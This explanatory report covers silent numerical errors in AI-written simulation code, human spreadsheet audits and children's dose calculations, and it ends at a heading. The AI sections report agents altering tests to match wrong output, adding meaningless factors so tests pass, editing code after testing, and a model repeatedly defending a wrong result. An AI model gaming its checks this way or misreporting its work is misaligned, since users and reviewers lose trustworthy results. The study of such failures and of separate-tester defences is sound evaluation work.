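| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% | 80.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
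| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% | 80.0% | 14.1% | 53.5% |

Running the code made every model more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but it didn't make Luna or GLM-5.2 more consistent. The highest Pass³ among the six models in either set-up was 78.8%, for Opus 5 in OpenHands.

A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is correct. This is easy if the wrong ones crash, but if all three return believable numbers, the user needs an independent way to check them. Someone who runs Opus 5 once in SimpleAgent and accepts the result gets correct code about 86% of the time.

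The comparison between SimpleAgent and OpenHands is less clear. OpenHands ran out of tokens or time in 83 of 510 trials, against 9 for SimpleAgent. Some OpenHands runs also used the web to download material from an earlier version of the benchmark.

### How wrong code passed its own tests

The agents submitted code in 926 of 1,020 trials, and 249 of those submissions (27%) were wrong. The share ranged from 12% for Opus 5 to 41% for Luna. Some of these programs may have crashed on the evaluator's inputs, so the figures aren't exact rates of silent errors. But in all 249 cases, the agent had run its own checks before submitting.

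Hamdi and colleagues sorted these cases by what was wrong with the agent's checking. One submission could fall into several categories.

| Weakness in the checking | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube aligned with the axes, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as a symmetric stiffness matrix to confirm its solver for the same task |
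| Tests sharing the code's error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the code and the expected results |
| Tests changed to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after testing | 6.0% | Luna edited a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version gave a negative total for permanent strain |
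| Tests too lenient | 4.4% | Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The shares are approximate because language models classified the cases. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each classified all 249 separately. All three assigned the same category to only 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra determined the category for the rest.

More than half of the cases combined thin coverage with generic checks. A cube with sides of length 1 is a particularly weak test because its side length, face area and volume are all 1, so code that uses the face area where it needs the volume would still give the right answer.

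Generic checks have a similar weakness. For a spring of stiffness k, the matrix that relates the forces on its two ends to their movements has the rows (k, −k) and (−k, k). In a correct program, this matrix is symmetric, and moving both ends the same distance in the same direction produces no force. But both properties hold for any value of k, so a spring four times too stiff would pass checks for them.

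Adding more tests doesn't help if they are based on the same wrong assumption as the code. *PLCWorld* (2026) reports an example in code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. A program passed all the checks an AI system had generated for it, but it couldn't finish its task in a simulated plant. The program and the checks were based on the same misinterpretation of the sensor signals.

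Kimi K3 altered the stress test, whereas in Nguyen's cosmology case an agent altered the code, adding a meaningless factor to make the tests pass. In both cases the tests ended up agreeing with the code, so a reviewer who saw only the final test results would have found nothing wrong.

Edits made after testing are the easiest problem to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the most recent run had ended without an error. It did not check that the submitted code was the code that had run.

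### A separate tester

The analysis led Hamdi and colleagues to try dividing the work between two agents. The coder writes the function and the tester decides whether to submit it. The tester works from the task description and can run the coder's program only in compiled form, so it cannot copy assumptions from the source code. It keeps its tests from one version of the function to the next. The coder receives written feedback and the names of the failed tests.

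With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%.

One of the reversed runs shows how the tester helped. Fable wrote a solver for a rubber-like material, and its result matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about ten decimal places. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra then shifted the whole boundary, which should move the interior by the same distance, but one interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version was correct. The shift is a generic consistency check, so such checks can find errors even though passing them proves little.

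This part of the study was exploratory and doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the separate tester. Neither Astra nor Fable was run as a single agent, so the only comparison is with their single-pass Pass³ scores of 68.8% and 79.4%. Some of the gain may have come simply from running the code.

The tester also approved some wrong programs. All six errors by the better pair occurred in the two tasks that required the models to write the Specht shape functions. A second model probably adds little protection when both models lack the same knowledge.

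A simpler requirement, that agents see measurements of the final part before finishing, also reduced errors in a study of agents that draw mechanical parts. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) examined parts that were valid solids and that the agent reported finished, and counted how many had the wrong geometry. When agents could finish without seeing measurements, 22 of 120 parts were wrong (18.3%), compared with 5 of 126 (4.0%) and 4 of 89 (4.5%) in two set-ups that supplied them. Without measurements, the error rate varied by model, from 8% for a Qwen model and 10% for Claude Sonnet to 31% for Claude Haiku and 37% for a DeepSeek model.

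### Units and input values

Finite element code like that in the Boston study usually works in any consistent set of units, so the study provides little evidence about unit errors. *Text2Model*, from early 2025, counted them. It gave three language models descriptions of 26 chemical reactors, with some values in units such as calories, and asked for simulation code.

The study counted two kinds of unit error separately. A unit conversion error is a mistake in converting a quantity to SI units when the program defines it. A unit conflict occurs when an equation combines quantities in different units, which leaves an unwanted factor in the result, such as 4.184 when calories are mixed with joules.

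| Model | Unit conversion errors | Unit conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 112 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reactor code | 41 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 63 |

The separate counts show that GPT-4o had a different problem from the untrained Llama model. It usually wrote the conversion factors into the code, where a reviewer could see them, but didn't apply them consistently. The trained Llama model converted each value before writing it into the code. But it had been trained on the same types of reactor that it was tested on. On four new types, it made 15 conversion errors, while GPT-4o made 5.

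The simulation software, Dymola, could have caught some of these errors, because it can check whether the units in an equation agree. The programming language, Modelica, has types such as `Concentration` that include a unit, but most of GPT-4o's programs declared quantities as `Real`, a plain number, which bypassed those checks. All three models are long out of date, so the counts don't indicate how often current models make such errors.

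More recent work has also found unit errors, mostly as individual cases. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in April and May 2026 to build a simulation of graphene growing on copper in a hot tube. In one version, Claude entered the molar mass of carbon as 12, but the program required kilograms per mole, so the value should have been 0.012.

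In another version, GPT set the speed of the gas entering the tube to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. Chiang and He don't give a cause, but GPT probably calculated the speed at the furnace temperature of 1,273 K instead of the 300 K at which the gas enters. At 1,273 K, the same flow of gas would move at 14.6 metres per second.

The error remained through at least 13 further prompts. The researcher had tested that stage by checking that the gas in the middle of the tube moved twice as fast as the gas at the inlet. That ratio is the same at any inlet speed, so the test could not detect an incorrect inlet speed. The correct speed can be calculated quickly by hand from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width.

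In one case, asking the AI system about a suspicious result made matters worse. In Claude's simulation, 98.5% of the copper was covered within half a second, about 200 times too fast, partly because a formula for gas density was inverted. Still, the coverage stayed between 0 and 100%, and the gas entering and leaving balanced. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude defended it three times, with increasingly elaborate physical arguments. One project by one beginner can't establish an error rate, but beginners are the people most likely to rely on such explanations.

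Unit errors can be harder to notice in optimisation code because its main output is a decision. *OptArgus* (2026) gives the example of a data centre scheduling its electricity use. The cost in each time slot is the price per kilowatt-hour times the power in kilowatts times the slot's length in hours. If the code leaves out the length and each slot lasts 15 minutes, the calculated cost is four times the true cost. The cheapest schedule would stay the same if electricity were the only cost, but if the program also weighs the cost of delaying jobs, it will delay too many of them to save on electricity.

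In structural design, a model may use the wrong length even when the unit is right. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) includes a check for confusion between a beam's span and its total length. The deflection of a simple beam under a uniform load grows with the fourth power of the span, so using the total length of a beam with two equal spans as the span would make the calculated deflection 16 times too large.

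Other reports describe unit errors without counting the silent ones. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) found molecular simulations with time steps and other settings that were wrong by orders of magnitude. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan spacecraft routes to asteroids. They describe mixed units and coordinate systems, such as confusing kilometres with metres or days with seconds, as the most critical and widespread source of error.

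Many of the spacecraft-planning errors caused visible failures, unlike the mistake on Mars Climate Orbiter. Either the route solver found no solution or the competition's validator rejected the plan. Gemini still often misdiagnosed these errors. For example, when the solver failed because it had received distances in astronomical units instead of kilometres, Gemini widened the range of launch dates.

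### Code that runs but solves a different problem

A simulation can use correct units and still solve the wrong equations. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this error with 220 problems for MOOSE, the open-source simulation platform that the graphene researcher used. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equations separately, so a program can reconstruct the equations from the file and compare them with the intended ones.

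The models wrote each file and then revised it to fix errors that occurred when it ran. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 40% of the 220 files ran but differed substantially from the intended physics, compared with 39% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. About half of the files that ran were wrong. A file counted as running if the solver started or if no error appeared within two seconds, so some of these may have failed later.

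Repairing a file can turn a visible error into a silent one. If part of the file refers to a material property that doesn't exist, the simulation stops with an error message, and models often fixed this by deleting that part. In one example, the deleted part described change over time, so the simulation ran normally but calculated a steady state.

When DeepSeek V4 Flash could consult the official documentation but not repair its files, 41.8% of them ran. After a round of repairs and some automatic fixes, 74.1% ran. The share that ran with the wrong physics rose by 22 percentage points, and the share with approximately the right physics by only 10.

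These figures may also leave out many wrong coefficients. Of 766 files with at least one discrepancy, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties. Those files scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 for matching the intended physics, and a file needed 0.85 to count as right. A material constant in the wrong unit could therefore pass this comparison even if it changed the results greatly.

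As with the finance workbooks, the errors that better models still make may be mostly silent. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 build simulations that track parts through a factory as its machines process them, break down and wait. It built a valid simulation in 93 of 108 attempts. Apart from a couple of runs that reached a token limit, the failed simulations ran but gave wrong answers.

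In this study the agent normally had to show that its simulation would build and run before finishing. Removing that requirement barely changed the number of valid attempts, from 24 of 27 to 23 of 27. Only a comparison with reference simulations exposed all the silent errors. That comparison allowed differences of up to 5% in output and 15% in waiting times, so simulations with smaller errors would have counted as valid.

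People made similar mistakes in the same study. Pernas-Álvarez built two of the simulations by hand for comparison and in both typed an average time into a field meant for a rate. For a machine that takes 3.3 minutes per part, this would mean 3.3 parts per minute, about 11 times too fast. The agent also rebuilt a welding workshop from a published study, and its results disagreed with the experts' original simulation. The original contained an error, and once the researchers corrected it, the two sets of results agreed within 1%.

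### Separating silent errors from loud and harmless ones

Most of these studies count an attempt as either right or wrong. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies errors by their effect and by whether a user would notice them. Its example is a simulation that moves atoms forward in time steps measured in femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). If the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds, using 1 is harmless because it only makes the simulation slower. Using 3 is a silent error because it gives wrong results without a crash. Using 10 is a loud error because it crashes the simulation. A larger mistake can therefore be less dangerous than a smaller one, because the user is more likely to notice it.

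Park and colleagues then ran a complete simulation 30 times to find how fast lithium ions move through a liquid battery electrolyte. In their system, Paimon, a coordinating GPT-5 agent gives tasks to specialised agents, and other language models review the work. Of Paimon's 30 runs, 22 had no errors, 4 had harmless ones and 4 had silent ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same instructions and tools had 12 silent errors and one loud one in 30 runs.

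The loud error was a wrong unit conversion. It caused no crash, but Park and colleagues counted it as loud because they expected a user to notice such an implausible result. They had not tuned the single agent for best performance, so the experiment doesn't show that several agents are generally better than one.

In a separate test, one misunderstood option caused nearly all the silent errors. The instructions said to remove the overall drift of the system, but GPT-5-mini chose the option `com` (centre of mass), which subtracts the motion of only the selected atoms, in this case the lithium ions. Only 1 of 100 scripts was correct. As in the Moorfields analysis, a majority vote over several runs would have selected the wrong result. When a second model marked the relevant passages in the software's manual, 66 of 100 scripts were correct.

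Whether an error is silent can also depend on what the agent tells the user. In four of Paimon's runs, the simulation was slightly too short for a reliable estimate, but the agent reported the result anyway. In three of them, it also said that the data were inadequate and recommended a longer run, so Park and colleagues classified the error as harmless. In the fourth, the agent gave no warning, and they classified the error as silent.

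## Audits and experiments on spreadsheet errors by people

Whether an AI system's error rate is high depends partly on how often people make the same mistakes. The longest record of human error comes from spreadsheets, which people have used for numerical programming since the 1980s, usually without formal testing. Most spreadsheet errors are silent. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) point out in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that spreadsheet authors therefore get little of the feedback that taught programmers to test.

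Panko (2007) reports in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that programmers spend 25–40% of their development time on testing, which cuts the share of faulty lines from 2–5% to 0.1–0.3%. People who build spreadsheets rarely do comparable testing.

### Audits of working spreadsheets

Published audits report very different error rates. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2000) combined seven audits covering 367 working spreadsheets and found errors in 24%. Among the 54 spreadsheets from audits in 1997 or later, 91% had errors. The overall figure is low mainly because 273 of the 367 came from one early audit by the UK tax authority, which counted only errors large enough to require more tax and found them in 11%. The later auditors, including the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, also generally used better methods. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko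 (2016) lists 85 closely inspected workbooks, 94% of which had errors.

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) showed that the average error rate in a similar compilation, 5.2% of cells, depends mainly on one source. Of the 43 workbooks used to calculate it, 30 came from a report by Lawrence and Lee on project-finance models, in which auditors queried 6.9% of the distinct formulas. A query isn't necessarily an error, and these were first versions, which the developers revised six times on average. Without those 30 workbooks, the average error rate falls to about 1.3% of cells, while the share of workbooks with errors falls only from 94% to 91%.

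In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) did their own audit of 50 workbooks from sources such as companies, a college, a state agency and the web. Trained students and recent graduates ran two checking programs on each workbook and then read the remaining formulas. This took an average of 3.25 hours per workbook. They found errors in 47 workbooks (also 94%, but in a different sample) and in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas.

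That 1.79% includes hard-coded numbers, such as a tax rate typed into a formula as 0.2 instead of read from a cell. Such a formula can give the right result until the rate changes, yet hard-coding accounted for 43% of the faulty cells. The percentage also counts every copy of a faulty formula. The median workbook had 1,294 formulas but only 105 or 193 distinct ones, depending on which program counted them. Workbooks with errors had a median of 7 separate errors, so counting only distinct formulas gives an error rate of very roughly 4% to 7%, two to four times as high.

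Auditors can also mistake an unusual formula for a wrong one. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, checked for this by discussing their findings with the people who had built the workbooks. Five organisations supplied five workbooks each. Two researchers audited each workbook independently, and together they raised 381 issues across the 25 workbooks. Only 117 turned out to be errors, and nine workbooks had none.

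Correcting 47 of those errors changed no results, often because a formula referred to a wrong cell that held the same value as the right one. Most of the other 70 changed a result by less than 10%. Four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error exceeded $100 million.

| Audit | Workbooks | What counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tax authority, 1992 | 273 | A mistake that required more tax | 11% |
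| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | A result at least 5% off | 91% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | A "major" error | 91% |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | An auditor's query about a first version | 100% |
| Powell and colleagues, 2007 | 25 | An error that the developer confirmed | 64% |
| Powell and colleagues, 2008 | 50 | A wrong formula or a risky hard-coded number | 94% |

The 64% may be too low, because the developers were volunteers who chose which workbook to submit. It may still be closer to the truth than 94%, since it excludes most hard-coding and the false alarms that only a developer could identify. None of the five workbooks from one small consulting firm had errors, and Powell and colleagues describe them as well designed and documented.

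### Building a spreadsheet from a written problem

Laboratory experiments avoid many of these difficulties because everyone works on the same problem and the researchers know the answer. Panko's 2000 compilation covers 1,170 spreadsheets built by about a thousand people. Errors occurred in 51% of the spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. The 2016 review found an average error rate of 3.9% of cells across 14 experiments with 967 people working alone. That is close to the 1.9% to 3.7% of lines that inspectors found faulty in four large collections of commercial software.

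Panko and Sprague designed the Wall Task to need almost no specialist knowledge. Participants use a spreadsheet to prepare a bid to build a wall in either of two materials. In four groups of students, between 24% and 42% of the spreadsheets were wrong. The 17 MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience did best, but the difference between them and the less experienced students in the same study was not statistically significant.

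In the problem, a crew of two works three eight-hour days, so the labour comes to 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours. Many people left out one of those numbers. Someone who forgets the crew size gets 24 hours, and someone who forgets the number of days gets 16. Both errors omit a factor from a multiplication, as Moonwell's did.

Researchers call this kind of mistake an omission and distinguish it from logic errors, such as JPMorgan's division by a sum instead of an average, and from mechanical errors, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. In one Wall Task experiment, 53% of the errors were omissions, 44% were logic errors and 3% were mechanical. With a different problem, the shares were 31%, 45% and 23%. In both cases, most errors came from misunderstanding the calculation or forgetting to include something.

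Building spreadsheets in groups can greatly reduce errors. In an experiment from 2000, 86% of the spreadsheets people built alone had errors, compared with 27% of those built by groups of three, though there were only 15 groups.

### How small error rates accumulate

Suppose each formula in a workbook has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that a single formula is right is 1 − e, and the chance that all n formulas are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

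1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1% per formula, the chance of at least one error in 100 formulas is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (typical of tested software) | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 3.9% (average in experiments) | 63% | 98% | Over 99% |

To keep the risk below 5% for 100 formulas, an author could make no more than about one error in every 2,000.

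The experiment with groups of three gives a rough test of the formula. People working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells, and groups made them in 1.0%. If the spreadsheet model took about 38 cells, the middle of the usual range, the formula predicts errors in 83% of the spreadsheets made by individuals and 32% of those made by groups. The actual figures were 86% and 27%.

The independence assumption is less realistic for workbooks in general, because errors cluster. An author who misunderstands a tax rule will make an error in every formula that depends on it, and some authors are more careful than others. In an extreme case, one workbook in ten could have errors in 10% of its formulas while the rest had none. The average error rate would be 1%, but only about 10% of workbooks with 100 formulas would contain an error, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent.

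Copied formulas break the assumption more directly. If someone writes a formula for January and copies it across the year, a mistake in it appears twelve times but was made only once. So n should be the number of distinct formulas, and e should be their error rate. With a 1% error rate, the 1,294 formulas in Powell and colleagues' median workbook would make an error almost certain, whereas 105 distinct formulas give a 65% chance. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies this calculation to the distinct formulas in a set of spreadsheets and obtains probabilities of 78% to 97%. Copying can also introduce new errors, because a spreadsheet program usually adjusts the cell references in each copy.

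An error in one cell doesn't always make the final result wrong. In the audit that developers checked, 40% of the errors had no effect on any result.

### Searching for errors

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to search a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They found 63% of the errors working alone and 83% when they met in groups of three. If each student had an independent 63% chance of noticing each error, at least one of the three would notice 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). The groups probably fell short because some errors were hard for everyone.

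Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found an average of 60% of the errors. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. In a later experiment, people who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the resulting numbers.

At these rates, one inspection often isn't enough. A workbook with 100 distinct formulas and an error rate of 2% has a 13% chance of being entirely correct. If an inspector finds 60% of the errors and the author corrects them without making new ones, the chance rises to 45%. A group that finds 83% raises it to 71%. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes every error is equally easy to find.

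Panko's 2000 review reports that individuals found close to 90% of errors only when the errors were typing or pointing mistakes in short formulas. They found far fewer logic errors and omissions. If someone forgets a cost, the workbook has no cell for an inspector to check.

Aurigemma and Panko found a similar pattern with errors that students had made naturally. They gave 44 faulty spreadsheets to other students, who found 54 of the 97 errors. These reviewers found 69% of the execution errors, in which the author had the right plan but entered it wrongly, and 48% of the planning errors, in which the plan itself was wrong. Planning errors made up 84% of the total.

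The evidence isn't entirely consistent, though. In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, 65 experienced users found a variable missing from a formula 58% of the time, but a mistyped data value only 32%. The missing variable may have been easier to find because users could examine the rest of the formula. A mistyped number can look normal to an inspector who doesn't have the original document.

Automated checks missed nearly all the natural errors in Aurigemma and Panko's study. Five students recorded whether Excel's error checker and a commercial program, Spreadsheet Professional, had usefully flagged each error. They recorded a useful flag in 5 of 970 cases. In the audit of 50 workbooks, by contrast, Spreadsheet Professional led auditors to most of the errors they found.

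One reason may be that the auditors also used the program's maps, which show where a formula breaks the pattern of its neighbours. Another may be that they had little time and no contact with the developers, so they may have missed planning errors that left no visible trace. A wrong formula copied consistently across a row matches its neighbours, so it looks regular on a map. The audit's 1.79% could therefore be too low for planning errors, although hard-coding makes it too high in other respects.

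People who build spreadsheets also greatly overestimate their own accuracy. In a 1999 experiment by Panko and Featherman, the median participant put the chance of having made an error at 10%, but 86% had made one. After learning this figure in class, well over half raised their hands when asked whether they were among the 14% who had made no errors. Panko attributes this to people remembering the errors they fix but having no idea how many remain, so that each correction makes them more confident.

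Using a workbook doesn't reliably expose its errors either. In an experiment by Teo and Tan, people built a spreadsheet and then changed some of its inputs to answer what-if questions. Only 13 of 70 corrected any errors during the what-if exercise, and the changes introduced many new ones.

### AI models on the same kinds of task

The nearest thing to a comparison with people is *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025), a paper from the 2025 conference of the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. Thorne gave models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 several problems from the older studies, including a version of the Wall Task. Each model had one attempt. On that task, four of the 20 models gave wrong bids, a failure rate of 20%, slightly below the 24% to 42% for people.

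All four wrong answers were believable prices. The bids from Mistral and an older GPT-4 model were £748.80 too high for each material, and those from Meta's model and Gemini 2.0 Flash were too high by about half that amount. Because the excess was the same for both materials, the mistake was probably in the labour cost, which the two walls share. Many people also got the labour cost wrong, but they left out a factor, which makes the bid too low.

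The two failure rates aren't strictly comparable. The human figures are the share of people in a group who made an error, while Thorne's is the share of models that failed when each tried the task once. Over repeated attempts, a given model might get the task right every time or only half the time. Researchers have also published the Wall Task repeatedly since 1998, so the task and its answer may have been in the models' training data.

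Thorne also tested the models as auditors. The main test used a small profit-and-loss spreadsheet for a computer chip factory, with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini-high found 11, and GPT-4o mini found 2. On average, the models found 67% of the errors, close to the 60% that people found in experiments with other spreadsheets.

Advanced models generally noticed wrong cell references, but many missed surface mistakes such as a unit price of 50 instead of 500. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern Panko describes in people, which suggests that a person and a model might find more errors together than either would alone. Thorne didn't test that combination. Some of the 12 errors were only misspelled labels, so the score doesn't purely measure how well the models find wrong numbers.

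The models did much worse on formulas for classifying triangles, which contained four planted logic errors. None detected that the functions for the shortest and middle sides returned the wrong variable. Several replaced a faulty formula with a correct one without reporting that the original was wrong. That would fix the result but leave an auditor with no record of the error.

The answer key for another task is doubtful. Thorne asked for monthly interest by the "bank method" and marked only 4 of 18 models correct. Thorne defines the method in one place as 30-day months in a 360-day year, and in another as the actual number of days divided by 360. Answers of both kinds were accepted, though they differ by 3% for a 31-day month. Five of the models marked wrong had calculated one twelfth of the yearly interest, which is exactly a month's interest under the 30-day definition.

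No published study appears to have given current AI models and people the same workbook to build or audit, under the same conditions and with the same grading. MBABench-2.0 and the benchmark by Garre and colleagues test stronger models than Thorne did, but neither makes this comparison. Thorne reused a problem about the cost of a passenger balloon from *The Wall and The Ball* (2008), an experiment that measured the share of cells people got wrong. But Thorne measured how far each model's final cost was from the correct one, so the two sets of results can't show whether people or models did better.

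## Hospital studies of dose calculation errors

Adults often get a standard dose, such as 1 g of paracetamol, but a child's dose usually depends on body weight, so doctors and nurses have to calculate it. Many children's medicines are liquids, so someone also has to convert milligrams to millilitres. Researchers have counted the errors in these calculations and tested several ways of catching them.

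### From milligrams per kilogram to millilitres

Suppose a one-year-old who weighs 8 kg needs epinephrine (adrenaline) at 0.01 mg per kg, and the nurse has a solution with 0.1 mg in each mL:

8 kg × 0.01 mg/kg = 0.08 mg

0.08 mg ÷ 0.1 mg/mL = 0.8 mL

A mistake can enter at every step:

| Step | Mistake | Dose given | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Enters 17.6, the weight in pounds, as kilograms | 0.176 mg in 1.76 mL | 2.2 |
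| Dose per kg | Types 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 0.8 mg in 8 mL | 10 |
| Unit | Reads 80 micrograms as 80 mg | 80 mg in 800 mL | 1,000 |
| Concentration | Draws 0.8 mL of undiluted drug, at 1 mg/mL | 0.8 mg in 0.8 mL | 10 |

A nurse would question a volume of 800 mL, which weighs a tenth as much as the child. The other volumes fit in a syringe, so they are less likely to raise suspicion. The concentration error is the hardest to notice because the volume is correct. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* warns that confusing these two strengths of adrenaline can be fatal.

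An infusion takes more steps because the nurse has to prepare the solution and convert minutes to hours as well as multiply by the weight. For norepinephrine at 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute, in a solution of 6 micrograms per mL, the pump rate for the same 8 kg child is 0.1 × 8 × 60 ÷ 6 = 8 mL per hour.

### Counting tenfold errors

Tenfold dose errors look rare in the reports that hospital staff file. *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales* (Tse and Tuthill, 2021) collected monthly reports from paediatricians and hospital pharmacists across Wales of any dose at least ten times too high or too low. They reported 50 errors in two years, or one for every 3,797 admissions. In 30 cases the child never received the drug. Five of the other 20 children suffered temporary harm, including one who needed intensive care.

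The Welsh errors involved 37 drugs, so extra care with a few dangerous ones would not have prevented most of them. The causes, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes*, included mixed-up units, misplaced decimal points and wrong conversions between concentrations. Staff also failed to multiply by the patient's weight, or multiplied by it when they shouldn't have, as the ordering system did in the UCSF overdose.

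Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012) describes a review that found 252 tenfold errors in five years of voluntary reports from a Toronto children's hospital. Staff intercepted most of them, but 22 harmed a patient. The main sources were calculation mistakes and wrongly programmed pumps. Almost 30% were underdoses, compared with 14% in Wales. Underdoses are probably harder to notice, because a child who doesn't improve may simply be very ill.

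Both counts depend on someone noticing the error and reporting it, which seldom happens. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) compared incident reports at two Australian children's hospitals with errors that researchers found themselves. An audit of 7,785 patients' records found 11,302 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 36. Forty of these errors had harmed a child, and staff had detected seven of those and reported four. Observers also watched nurses give 5,137 doses and counted 2,883 errors, none of which appeared in the reporting system. Staff probably notice tenfold errors more often than most other errors, so these figures can't be used to scale up the Welsh count, but that count is almost certainly too low.

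Audits have a different bias, because they count many faults that don't involve a wrong number. In *The incidence and nature of prescribing and medication administration errors*, Ghaleb, Barber and colleagues (2010) reviewed drug charts, watched nurses at work and found errors in 13% of prescriptions for children. Of these errors, 41% were incomplete prescriptions and 24% were unsuitable abbreviations, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Prescribing errors in children*. A chart audit also can't show that a nurse later used the undiluted drug.

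Direct observation can reveal that mistake, but it covers too few patients to measure rare errors. At the Welsh rate, the 1,530 patients in Li and colleagues' study would have had less than one tenfold error in total. Nurses may also take more care when someone is watching. The rate seems to be far higher in emergencies. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* (Siebert, Ehrler and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of one tenfold error in every 32 prescriptions in children's emergency departments.

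Much less data exists on how often pounds are confused with kilograms. *A validation of newly developed weight estimating tape for Korean pediatric patients* cites research attributing more than 30% of dosing errors in children to weight-related errors, but that category is much broader than mixed-up units.

Chart audits could easily miss this unit error because the dose agrees with the recorded weight. Nor would the 8 kg child's recorded weight of 17.6 kg look unusual by itself, since it is ordinary for a five-year-old. Only a comparison with the child's age, an earlier weight or the child's actual size would expose the mistake. Patient Safety Solutions points out that every dose calculated from the record will be wrong until someone catches the error.

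### A calculating app in simulated emergencies

If arithmetic causes many of these errors, software that does the arithmetic should prevent them. Martínez-Serrano, Ruiz-Rojo and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, tested this with 105 nurses from six Spanish hospitals. Each nurse treated a manikin representing the 8 kg child in the example above. The researchers randomly assigned 53 nurses to a phone app called PEDIDOSIS and 52 to conventional methods, such as printed tables, a calculator or no aid. PEDIDOSIS, which does not use AI, multiplies stored doses by the child's weight and displays how much drug to draw up and how to dilute it.

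Each nurse gave three injections and then norepinephrine at two rates, while a head-mounted camera recorded the work. With conventional methods, 36.2% of doses were off by more than 10%, compared with 15.5% with the app. The share of doses off by at least 25% fell from 18.5% to 5.7%. The table counts any deviation from the correct dose.

| Drug | Wrong with conventional methods | Wrong with the app |
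|---|---|---|
| Epinephrine | 36.5% | 13.2% |
| Sodium bicarbonate | 34.6% | 7.5% |
| Midazolam | 34.6% | 18.9% |
| Norepinephrine, first rate | 76.9% | 45.3% |
| Norepinephrine, second rate | 76.9% | 47.2% |

Norepinephrine accounted for 49 of the 70 wrong doses in the app group. Many of these deviations were trivial, since the middle half of the nurses' solutions contained between 5.9 and 6 micrograms per mL. But at least 20 of the norepinephrine doses were more than 10% wrong, because 41 doses overall were wrong by that much and the three injections produced only 21 wrong doses.

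The cause was probably the solution in the syringe rather than the calculation, because all 53 app users set the pump to the correct first rate of 8 mL per hour. The app displayed the right amounts but could not measure what the nurse drew up. Nurses also diluted epinephrine wrongly in 9 of 53 cases with the app, not much better than 13 of 52 without it. Changing to the second norepinephrine rate took about five seconds, too little time to prepare a new syringe, so one wrong dilution would have made both doses wrong.

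The trial may overstate the app's benefit, because the app's developers helped run it and the people who scored the videos knew which nurses had used the app. But the nurses had only a few minutes to learn the app, which may have reduced the benefit. Siebert and colleagues' earlier, much smaller trial of a different app showed a larger difference, with 14 of 20 doses wrong by conventional methods and none wrong with the app.

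### Nurses and language models on nine questions

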